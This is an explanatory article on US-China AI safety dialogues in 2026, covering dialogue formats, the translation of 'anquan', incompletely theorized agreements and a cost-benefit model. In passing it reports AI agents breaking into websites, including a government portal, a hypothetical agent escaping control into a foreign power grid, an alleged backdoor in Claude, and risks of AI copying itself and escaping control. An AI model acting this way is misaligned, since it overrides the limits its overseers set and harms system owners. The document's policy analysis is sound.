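# Joint AI safety dialogue between parties that disagree about AI risk

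## What a joint AI safety dialogue is and what the parties disagree about

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI), and to open a line to communicate about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contains both announcements, which match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology.

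A joint AI safety dialogue is a series of regular talks between parties about AI risks and how to reduce them, with no obligation to reach an agreement. The parties are usually states, though universities and research institutes also hold such talks. They do so mainly because an AI system built in one country can do harm in another. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, agents (AI programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision) from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into websites in 2026, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar incidents. The newspaper also names the hacking of infrastructure and AI help with biological weapons as dangers that worry both Washington and Beijing.

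The two governments have different ideas of what AI risk is. How much that matters depends on what they are trying to do together. The word "agreement" is confusing here because people use it for arrangements that require very different things.

### Dialogue, channel, measure, treaty

A dialogue requires the least, because the parties only have to agree to meet, on who comes, and on an agenda loose enough for both. They don't need a common view of the risks, and finding out where they differ may be the point of meeting. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that such an exchange should be a regular sharing of information, plans and research on how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models, not a negotiation in which one side gives something up in return for what the other side does. The September texts fit that description, since both governments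 promise only to "exchange views". In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The parties may want the dialogue for different reasons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observes that China seemed to treat earlier official talks as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much like past climate talks, while the American side treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun similarly called the new dialogue integral to a "constructive" relationship of "strategic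 stability", and said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide. Both sides can attend with these different aims, but the aims could conflict later if China came to judge the talks by the state of the relationship and the United States by what it had learned about models.

An incident channel, a standing line with named contacts, requires more agreement, but only about when to use it. It is of little use unless both sides have some idea of which events meet the notification threshold, and neither September text contains one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what notice each side would give the other. The parties don't have to settle larger questions. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control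 and got into the computers of a foreign power grid, one government might classify that as an engineering failure and the other as a breach of national security, but they could still have agreed beforehand to use the channel.

Confidence-building measures lower the chance that one side misreads the other, without limiting what either may own or build. The standard example is advance notice of a military exercise. These measures are harder than talking because the parties have to agree on particular conduct and carry it out, but they can have different reasons for thinking it worthwhile.

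The categories overlap, since a channel can itself be a confidence-building measure, and a dialogue is where officials would work one out. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants the two governments to begin with designated AI emergency contact points between relevant agencies. Xiao describes these as an initial confidence-building measure that could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. Xiao also suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. These go further than notification, because a government that took such a list seriously would give up things it can now do.

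A binding agreement needs far more than any of these, because the parties must define the system or act it covers, write down obligations, and find a way to check each other's compliance. They can hold a dialogue for years while disagreeing about what AI risk means, but they would have to confront that disagreement in the first article of a treaty. Nobody in either government has proposed one. President Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Brookings allows for red lines and limits on releasing models, but only after a gradual process has restored some minimum of trust.

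Some diplomatic outcomes fit none of these categories. Later the same day, Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Bessent then told the broadcaster CNBC that the two men had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement after the talks included the point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The principle is therefore one that a minister from one side attributes to both leaders. Officials could build on it, but it sets up no contact and no duty to notify, and without a text it would be hard to say what counts as breaking it.

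### Who takes part

Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks, such as the September dialogue, are between governments. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts, and the officials often attend in a private capacity so that they can speak more freely. Track 2 talks include no serving officials, only people such as academics, company scientists and retired diplomats.

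All of these tracks exist because of what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialised safety groups hold much of the knowledge about the most advanced AI systems, while governments hold the power to make policy or manage a crisis. A Track 1 delegation can commit its country but may not know much about how a model fails in testing, whereas a Track 2 group may have that knowledge but can't commit its country.

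Track 2 dialogues can discuss awkward subjects at length. One well-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior scientists from China and the West. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), a non-government body in New York, published a consensus agreement from another Track 2 dialogue, on the digital economy. The agreement covers the US government's part-ownership of the chipmaker Intel, the "chip tax" on sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China, and Chinese plans for spreading AI through the economy. Two foreign ministries would be unlikely to sign a joint text on those matters. The Track 2 participants were free to agree on one, but it binds nobody.

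Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers now have few opportunities to meet directly, and that people need to be able to take part without worrying about their future travel or trouble for their employers. She suggests virtual platforms or meetings in third countries. Her own centre has taken part in Track 2 talks, so she is not a neutral judge of their value, but she does not present them as a substitute for talks between officials. She says experts have already gone over many of the technical issues, and the remaining obstacles are mostly political.

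### What counts as a risk

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". English speakers who work on AI usually use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" to mean protection against somebody who intends harm, such as a hacker or a hostile state. A Chinese official can say *anquan* without specifying which they mean, but a translator has to choose one of the English words.

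English reports of Xi's remarks to Trump on 19 November differed over whether to translate the Chinese word as "safety" or "security". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi wants both countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI. Rediff, also citing Xinhua, uses "security risks". Reuters chose "safety" in a report published as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The problem didn't arise in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, because the Portuguese *segurança* is as broad as the Chinese word. An American official who reads "safety risks" will probably think of testing models before release, while one who reads "security risks" may think of Chinese hackers or wonder whether Xi means American ones.

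The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as both "safety" and "security" within a single sentence. *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, written in January 2024 by the Tsinghua researchers Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, uses it three times in one sentence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the Chinese alongside an English translation, which refers to AI "safety" governance, non-traditional "security" and traditional "security". Each choice is sensible, since "AI safety" and "non-traditional security" (threats such as crime and terrorism, which don't come from armies) are both set phrases, but English readers miss the connection between them. Wang and Zhu treat AI governance as part of *anquan* in general and ask which branch of *anquan* offers more room for consensus.

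A glossary could resolve much of that, but not the underlying difference in scope. Wang and Zhu's list of what the two governments might do together includes joint work against crime and terrorism, so that irresponsible uses of technology do not disrupt "political stability and public safety". Chinese policy is just as broad. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese cybersecurity authorities published in September 2025, sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and those that follow from its wider effects on society. It covers flawed models, poisoned data, the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control. An American specialist would recognise nearly all of these risks. The framework also lists harmful content, which would be harder to agree on because Chinese regulators'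 definition of harmful information includes political speech that American law protects.

American terminology has also changed. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national-security risks. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. Xiao interprets them as placing AI safety and security "firmly within a national security framework". By her account, they concentrate on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military applications and malicious use, and promote evaluations of the most advanced models and close cooperation between government and companies. Xiao is a Chinese scholar and her essay argues for cooperation, so she had a reason to emphasise what the two countries share.

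This brings the American usage closer to *anquan* in one respect, since both governments now put accidents and attacks under the heading of security. They still want to secure different things. The American documents, as Xiao describes them, are about attackers, infrastructure and dangerous capabilities, while the Chinese ones cover those and the political order too. But the American side also brings politics into it. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its approach to AI and then roll it out to the world. To a Chinese official, that phrase could sound roughly as political as "political stability" sounds to an American.

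The two sides also differ over what to call the technology. On 22 September Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications, and after the summit he wrote that Xi seemed to like the change, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. The White House said that the two sides had agreed on the term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it respects the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), and Chinese officials kept saying "AI".

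The difference in terminology was easy to handle diplomatically because everyone knew which technology the other side meant, but it could still confuse outsiders. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. In that sense, a channel for "SI incidents" would go unused until such AI existed, whereas the White House means incidents with any kind of AI. VOA's report on the November meeting uses "SI" in the president's sense, then quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calling for a ban on "artificial superintelligence", by which she did not mean all AI.

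### Where the danger comes from

The two governments say similar things about misuse by non-state actors, which is an easier subject for them partly because neither side is the culprit. Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, Quartz (2026) reported. Xi proposed in September that the two countries jointly prevent "abuse and misuse", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account in Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026). Both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

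Loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system that acts in ways its developers or users did not intend and cannot stop, looks like common ground too. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent named uncontrollable autonomous agents as a subject for future talks, alongside the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Xi has said repeatedly that AI must remain under human control, but "human control" can mean several things. It can mean a developer's ability to shut down a misbehaving agent, which seems to be what Bessent had in mind in September. In November he applied the idea to military decisions. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi mentioned it alongside laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which suggests something closer to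 state control over the technology as a whole. These meanings are compatible, but they would require quite different work from officials.

Another issue is whose systems fail. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told ThePrint that Chinese officials have expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. OpenAI, the company best known for AI failures in 2026, is American. From Beijing's perspective, loss of control is therefore partly a danger from abroad, caused by another government's lax regulation.

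The parties disagree most sharply about rivalry. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths in AI rather than erect barriers against each other. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) quotes his warning in July that unequal access to the technology could create "new historical injustices". Wang and Zhu had already listed the misuse of export controls as a subject for an AI dialogue, alongside crime and terrorism. American officials, however, regard those controls as protection. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened them by limiting the use of some advanced chips and servers over remote connections, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as Global Times reported. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the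 United States would restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

Each country has also begun to treat the other's products as a hazard. Xiao gives an example from each side. The Trump administration restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. China's National Vulnerability Database reported what it described as a backdoor in Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude.

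Some analysts combine these causes. The Center for International Security and Strategy warns that, where major powers already distrust each other deeply, one side could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. In Xiao's account, an AI system gives a false warning or takes an unintended action online, and officials in the other country see what looks like an attack. They have little time or information to decide whether it was one, so they retaliate, and the accident becomes a security crisis. In this scenario, the crisis requires both the original fault and the rivalry, so a government that blames only one of them could still see the use of a warning line. Bessent himself gave preventing misunderstandings as one purpose of the dialogue.

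The mechanism is plausible, but so far it rests mostly on argument. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios are still lacking for how AI errors could start a war, or escalate or prolong a conflict. He thinks governments should work out these scenarios before the lack of them causes harm.

### How likely and how grave

Trump told the APEC leaders that super intelligence is "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need very careful management. Earlier in the autumn he had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi asked for closer coordination so that AI always remains under human control. AFP wrote in September that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, while Xi took a more measured tone.

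Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) fairly contrasts the two November statements as different approaches to governance. The statements barely conflict on how severe the risk is, because Trump was talking about who should be allowed to make rules and Xi about the condition in which the technology should end up. A person could accept both, and hold that humans must stay in control and that no international body should have a say in how. Neither man gave any probability of catastrophe in these remarks or described what one would look like. They plainly differ over the remedy, since Chinese officials want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and Trump wants no global governance at all.

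An episode in September gives another reason for caution about public statements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI and for cooperation with China to that end. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Trump said that existential fears were a ploy to give China an advantage in the race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" designed to give the advantage to the United States. Both governments dismissed much the same warnings as helping the other side, which suggests that what a government says about severity depends partly on who it thinks would gain from a slowdown. It doesn't show what either government privately believes about the danger. Both sides softened their tone within weeks, which the upcoming summit could explain without any new finding about AI.

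Official documents are a somewhat better guide than speeches, and in China they have gone further than academic opinion had shortly before. In January 2024 Wang and Zhu wrote that the supposed extinction of humanity by AI had "a certain color of science fiction and romanticism", and that AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to that of nuclear weapons. The 2025 framework includes the risk that a future AI could acquire resources by itself, copy itself and escape human control. Listing a risk does not mean considering it likely, though, and the framework lists this one alongside many far more ordinary problems.

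### Neither country has one view

Phrases like "the American view" are shorthand, and they were especially inaccurate in November 2026. Three days after Trump's speech, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in which he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence vastly more capable than people in every field. Ansari reposted it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had already called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the advance of the most capable systems. Even Amodei does not fit neatly on one side, because he wants to cooperate with China on regulation and also to prevent it from becoming the dominant AI power.

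The administration is also divided. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing sees "friendly pockets" in Trump's team with whom it needs to negotiate. The split does not follow departmental lines neatly. Bessent has been the chief public advocate of the dialogue, yet his Treasury helped draft the latest chip restrictions.

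Disagreement in China is harder to see from outside because people there have less freedom to criticise official policy in print, but some of it is visible. Wang Yifan and Zhu treated extinction as close to fiction, whereas Xiao, at the same university two and a half years later, treats failures of frontier systems as a matter for crisis management. She points out that Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of its competitor Z.ai, have begun to speak publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need for safety evaluation. She also criticises her own government, which by early September had not set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and had left others to shape it.

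This may be partly because several Chinese bodies claim a role in AI policy. Quartz reported that the Chinese government would need about a month of internal consultation to decide which ministries' officials to send, and that it wanted technical rather than political talks. According to Geopolitechs, the agencies supporting the earlier talks included the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content. A delegation led by the Cyberspace Administration would probably bring a different list of AI risks from one led by the science ministry, and American officials could mistake either list for China's overall view.

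## The view that rivals can agree on steps and leave the reasons aside

If neither government has a single view of AI risk, the two could take a very long time to reach a shared one. Some officials and scholars think that, rather than wait, the two sides should find and take steps that both are willing to take, each for its own reasons.

### The argument

People often want the same thing done for different reasons. Two governments could both want a telephone line for AI incidents, one because it fears that an AI agent will escape its developer's control and the other because it fears that somebody will mistake such an escape for an attack. They wouldn't have to settle which danger is greater before setting up the line.

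The argument also holds only if some steps would help each party whatever it believes about AI risk. This is a claim about AI rather than about people in general, and it could be false. The best candidates are steps that provide information or more time. Suppose traffic from servers in one country takes down a hospital network in the other. The second country's government will want to know quickly whether anybody did it on purpose, because the answer affects what it does next. This is true whether it thinks of AI mainly as a tool for criminals or mainly as a technology that its makers don't fully control.

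Negotiators must then be able to describe the step without using anybody's theory of risk. "Each side will name an office that answers at any hour" meets this condition, but "each side will report dangerous AI" does not, because officials would have to know what counts as dangerous, which is what the parties disagree about. Many real proposals fall somewhere in between. An incident channel, for instance, needs a threshold for reporting, and the dispute could return when officials try to write one.

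If rivals can agree on some steps without agreeing on the reasons for them, talks can start with those steps. Someone who accepts this argument can still think the reasons matter a great deal, or that the talks will never produce a treaty. They only have to accept that disagreement over reasons doesn't by itself justify refusing to start.

### Where the idea comes from

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the idea its usual name in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He described how people in legal disputes settle cases by agreeing on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without trying to agree on fundamental principle. For example, two judges might disagree about whether punishment should deter crime or give criminals what they deserve, but still agree that a particular sentence is too long.

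Sunstein recommends that people who are stuck on an abstraction turn to something more specific. People who disagree over details often do the reverse and look for common ground in broad values. The idea is older than Sunstein's name for it, and his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, open with a passage in which John Stuart Mill observes that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

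In the lectures, Sunstein suggests that such agreements matter well outside the law. His main examples are legal, though, and judges have two advantages over diplomats. They share a body of law, and they have to decide the case in front of them, while two governments can end their talks without deciding anything.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract formulations such as "freedom of speech". Abstract formulations help people write constitutions when they disagree about almost everything else. Diplomats are very good at producing them, and "AI must remain under human control" is an example. Such a phrase can be useful in a constitution because courts spend the following decades deciding what it means, case by case. No court will do that for a statement by the United States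 and China, so the view is much stronger when the two sides agree on a practice.

The "overlapping consensus" of the philosopher John Rawls requires more agreement than this, though people sometimes treat the two ideas as the same. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) wanted to explain how a democracy can hold together when its citizens follow religions and philosophies that contradict each other. He thought that each group could support the same conception of justice for reasons drawn from its own doctrine, religious for a believer and secular for an atheist. Like Sunstein's judges, they would disagree about the grounds, but they would agree on a principle rather than on a particular act, and they would support it because they thought it right. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that rests only on self-interest or group interest, which he thought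 could not be stable because it depends on a "fortuitous conjunction of contingencies".

By that standard a US-China incident channel would be a modus vivendi, and Rawls would expect it to last only as long as it suited both governments. That warning is fair, but Rawls was writing about constitutions that have to survive for generations, and he left relations between states for later work. A channel that suited both governments for ten years would be a success. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, also argues for revising Rawls's view that prudence is too self-regarding to motivate cooperation or restraint.

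The favourite historical example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with bitterly opposed ideologies had said they agreed on a list of rights "providing we are not asked why", as the Catholic Herald quotes him. Maritain still thought the reasons mattered, and he believed his own were the true ones. In a passage that Elinor Gardner quotes, he called such practical agreement "the last refuge of intellectual agreement among men", but he thought it was enough for a great work.

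The anthropologist Mark Goodale gives a messier history in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights Back to the Future* (2018). In 1947 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires about the philosophical foundations of human rights and got around sixty replies. A committee of experts drew conclusions from them and sent these to the Commission on Human Rights, which was responsible for the declaration. Most of the commission's members had not known about the survey, and they reacted with confusion and even anger. They voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to pass the report on to member states or use it in the drafting. UNESCO later published many of the replies in a book with an introduction by Maritain. In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale says that one well-known history of the declaration bases its account of the committee mainly on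 that book.

This weakens the story more than the argument, because government delegates did adopt a declaration with no agreed philosophy behind it, after turning down the chance to consider one. But by Goodale's account, the vote looks more like a quarrel over whose job it was than a wise decision to leave the reasons aside. The people who answered the survey didn't agree either. The British art historian Herbert Read replied that words like "rights" and "freedoms" could not cross borders "without ambiguity and misunderstanding". A declaration is also easier to agree on than a working channel, because a government can sign a list of rights and then decide for itself what they require.

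Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy, applying it to two camps of researchers rather than two states. One camp worries about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and the other about the far more powerful systems that may come later. Stix and Maas propose that people set a theoretical disagreement aside when they can't expect to resolve it soon and a practical problem is urgent. For example, both camps might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that others could misuse, some because of criminals and misinformation, and others because of where the open development of advanced AI could lead.

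The United States and China seem to meet both conditions. They are unlikely to agree soon on whether political speech belongs on a list of AI risks, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 made the practical problem urgent. Stix and Maas admit that someone could dispute the urgency or think the underlying debate is easier to settle than it looks. A larger weakness in the comparison is that Stix and Maas's two camps both want responsible AI policy and differ mostly over which problems deserve attention, while the two governments are also trying to get ahead of each other.

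### Who holds the view now

Bessent stated this view unusually plainly for an official on 10 November 2026, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he told the audience to "harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries. He said their interests would not always coincide and their approaches would not always converge. He still expected the incident channel and the comparison of testing methods to go ahead, without waiting for the differences to shrink. He said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which could mean their political systems or their AI systems. Bessent was about to travel to the Shenzhen summit, where he wanted to advance the dialogue, so he had a motive to make it sound achievable.

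The fullest American argument for this view comes from Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, whose Brookings proposal calls for governments to exchange information without bargaining. Each government would choose its own tests and safeguards on their merits and tell the other about them. Neither would adopt a safeguard only because the other had promised to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a word they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

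Their model is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but not the policy, which each side thought sensible for its own reasons. If they are right, this is almost a pure case of agreement without shared reasons, but neither government gave anything up by making the statement. It is therefore weak evidence that the method can lead a government to do something it wouldn't have done anyway.

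MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, were partly arguing against proposals they thought too ambitious for the next phase. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wanted a crisis management mechanism, with red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. Two months after the Brookings piece, the two governments agreed on an incident channel, which was part of what Triolo wanted, but without red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander had left some room for this, since they thought the parties might promise to contact each other between meetings about urgent events.

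McGuire wants the United States to tighten its controls on technology exports to China, but he doesn't think this rules out working with China on AI safety. He and a Chinese official who opposes the controls could support the same safety talks.

Several Chinese scholars argued for narrow cooperation when Trump visited China in May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects their opinions, none of which is official policy. Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared". Her examples include technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, and joint or parallel exercises simulating an AI emergency. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao would start with the nuclear statement, extending it to other nuclear powers and working out in more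 detail what it requires.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai gives a different reason to keep theory out of the talks. She would like the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models, but she says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks for assessing risk that the United States had defined alone. If Chinese officials fear that a common theory of risk will turn out to be the American one, they will find it easier to join talks that don't require a common theory.

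None of these people wants to set the reasons aside permanently. Xiao's list includes a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, and the Brookings authors hope for a "common understanding" of a short list of risks. They treat shared understanding as a possible result of talks, not a condition for holding them.

### A small model

Some arithmetic shows how much a disagreement over the size of the risk matters. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a party accepts a measure when

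p × r × L > c

Here p is the party's own estimate of the probability of a serious incident in a given year, and L is the loss the incident would cause. The measure would avoid a share r of that loss and cost the party c a year.

Suppose L is $50 billion and r is 0.1, so the measure avoids a tenth of the loss. Side A puts the probability at 0.10 and side B at 0.02. The measure is then worth 0.10 × 0.1 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion a year to A, and $0.1 billion a year to B.

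| Measure | Yearly cost to each side | Side A (benefit $0.5bn) | Side B (benefit $0.1bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | $0.01bn | Accepts | Accepts |
| Medium-cost measure | $0.3bn | Accepts | Refuses |
| Very costly measure | $5bn | Refuses | Refuses |

A real measure that cost $5 billion would presumably avoid more than a tenth of the loss, but the table keeps r the same so that only the cost changes.

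The two sides can set up a channel even though their probability estimates differ fivefold, but each can spend at most $0.1 billion a year on it, because that is what it is worth to the less worried side. Disagreement over severity therefore limits how much a joint measure can cost, without necessarily preventing one.

In the model, the Brookings rule against bargaining also excludes some measures that could benefit both sides. With the medium-cost measure, A gains $0.2 billion and B loses $0.2 billion, so if A paid B that amount, both would just break even. If the measure cost each of them between $0.1 billion and $0.3 billion, A could pay B enough to leave both better off. Between governments, the payment would probably be a concession on something like chips or tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander rule that out, and so give up every measure in that range. They may be right to, since a government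 that gets concessions for attending safety talks can threaten to walk out whenever it wants a larger one.

### When the sides blame different causes

A disagreement over causes is harder to set aside, because it changes r. Suppose the measure is an exchange of methods for testing models, at the same $0.01 billion a year as the channel. Side A still thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an incident, but it expects hackers to be the cause rather than badly tested models, and thinks better testing would avoid only a thousandth of the loss. The exchange is worth 0.10 × 0.001 × $50 billion = $0.005 billion to A, or half of what it costs. A refuses, though it is the more worried side and the measure is cheap. B accepts, because it blames bad testing and still thinks the exchange would avoid a tenth of the loss (r = 0.1).

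The two governments could easily end up in this position, because the American documents Xiao describes focus on attackers, while Chinese officials worry about lax American regulation.

This is less of a problem for a warning line than for most measures. A call can help prevent a misreading whatever caused the incident, which is one reason people compare such a line with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. But the line's value to each government depends on the other, because a government learns only from what the other side tells it. If it doubts that the other side will call or tell the truth, it will set r close to zero. The nuclear statement didn't depend on the other side in this way, because each country could keep humans in charge of its own weapons without help.

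The cost is also less certain than the table suggests. The $0.01 billion might pay for staff and equipment, but a government that uses the line also reveals to a rival that one of its systems has failed, and perhaps what that system can do.

### When the words are vague

Stix and Maas warn that people may think they have agreed on a policy when they have only agreed on a phrase. They contrast a certification scheme that names particular safety tests with a sentence such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". The sentence is so broad that nobody has to do anything, and it can also discourage people from arguing openly about principles they still disagree on. They call this outcome the worst of both worlds. An agreement that skips the reasons may also break down suddenly when a new question comes up, because nobody has worked out the agreement's limits.

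The nuclear statement shows how this could happen. Sun thinks that a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that the two countries therefore need red lines they can both accept. Suppose AI sorts radar warnings and recommends a response, and an officer has four minutes to approve it. One government might sincerely believe that its own system keeps a human in control and that the other's doesn't. The disagreement could go unnoticed until a missile alarm, when the governments would have little time to discuss it.

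Vague wording can still help get a text signed, and officials can make it more exact in later meetings, which is roughly what Sun proposes for the nuclear statement. This only works if those meetings take place before a crisis.

Stix and Maas also worry that people who settle too early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led them to a better one. That danger seems small here because there was little conversation to cut short. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks between 2024 and the summit in May 2026.

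### When one side sees almost no danger

In the model, a government that put the chance of an incident below 0.2 per cent a year would refuse even the $0.01 billion channel. Many Chinese experts may have been close to this position two years ago. *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, published by Project Syndicate in August 2024, reports that they saw the risks as rather abstract or distant, while American export controls were doing concrete harm to China's AI industry. Many thought the American negotiating strategy was disingenuous, or a trick to keep China in second place. At the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side resisted American efforts to discuss AI risks separately from export controls.

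The article nonetheless concludes that different goals in some areas need not prevent useful talks in others, and that talks should aim to solve a specific problem with a particular use of AI. Its example is fentanyl, on which Chinese and American agencies began to cooperate on law enforcement and share intelligence. This is good evidence that the two states can work together on a narrow problem while they disagree about much else, but weaker evidence for leaving politics out, because the agencies' work followed a high-level political agreement.

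By May 2026 some Chinese experts had become more worried. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, wrote that managing the risks of AI had become a global issue. It pointed to Claude Mythos, the AI model that Anthropic held back from public release in April after it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. In the model above, p or L had gone up without the two countries having to settle any theory. A summit was also coming, so it's hard to know how much of the change was due to Mythos.

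A government that still saw almost no danger might join the talks for other reasons. Project Syndicate observes that Washington and Beijing both care about being seen to talk to each other. That would be enough for a government to send a delegation and sign a statement, but probably not enough for it to keep engineers on call at night or call a rival to admit that one of its AI systems had escaped its control.

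## The view that terms and evidence must be shared first

Other people doubt that two governments can safely adopt a measure while setting aside their reasons for it. If American and Chinese officials use the same words for different things, or judge the risks from different evidence, they may sign a measure that looks sensible and later find that they never agreed on it. The doubters want the two sides to compare definitions and assess the risks together before committing to anything important.

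### What can go wrong

A promise to ban autonomous weapons could mislead if the parties define the term differently. American and Chinese experts have each published a glossary of what the main terms in military AI mean in their own country. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. The definition covers weapons that a soldier can still call off.

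The Chinese list is *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), where Xiao works. The list follows a paper that the Chinese government submitted to United Nations arms talks in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A weapon is unacceptable only if it meets all five conditions: it is lethal, works without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that people can't predict.

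Suppose China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and the United States accepted. American officials might think China had given up drones that choose their own targets. But under China's definition, a drone with a working off switch is not unacceptable, so China could keep building such drones. The Americans would then suspect China of cheating, even though it had kept its promise.

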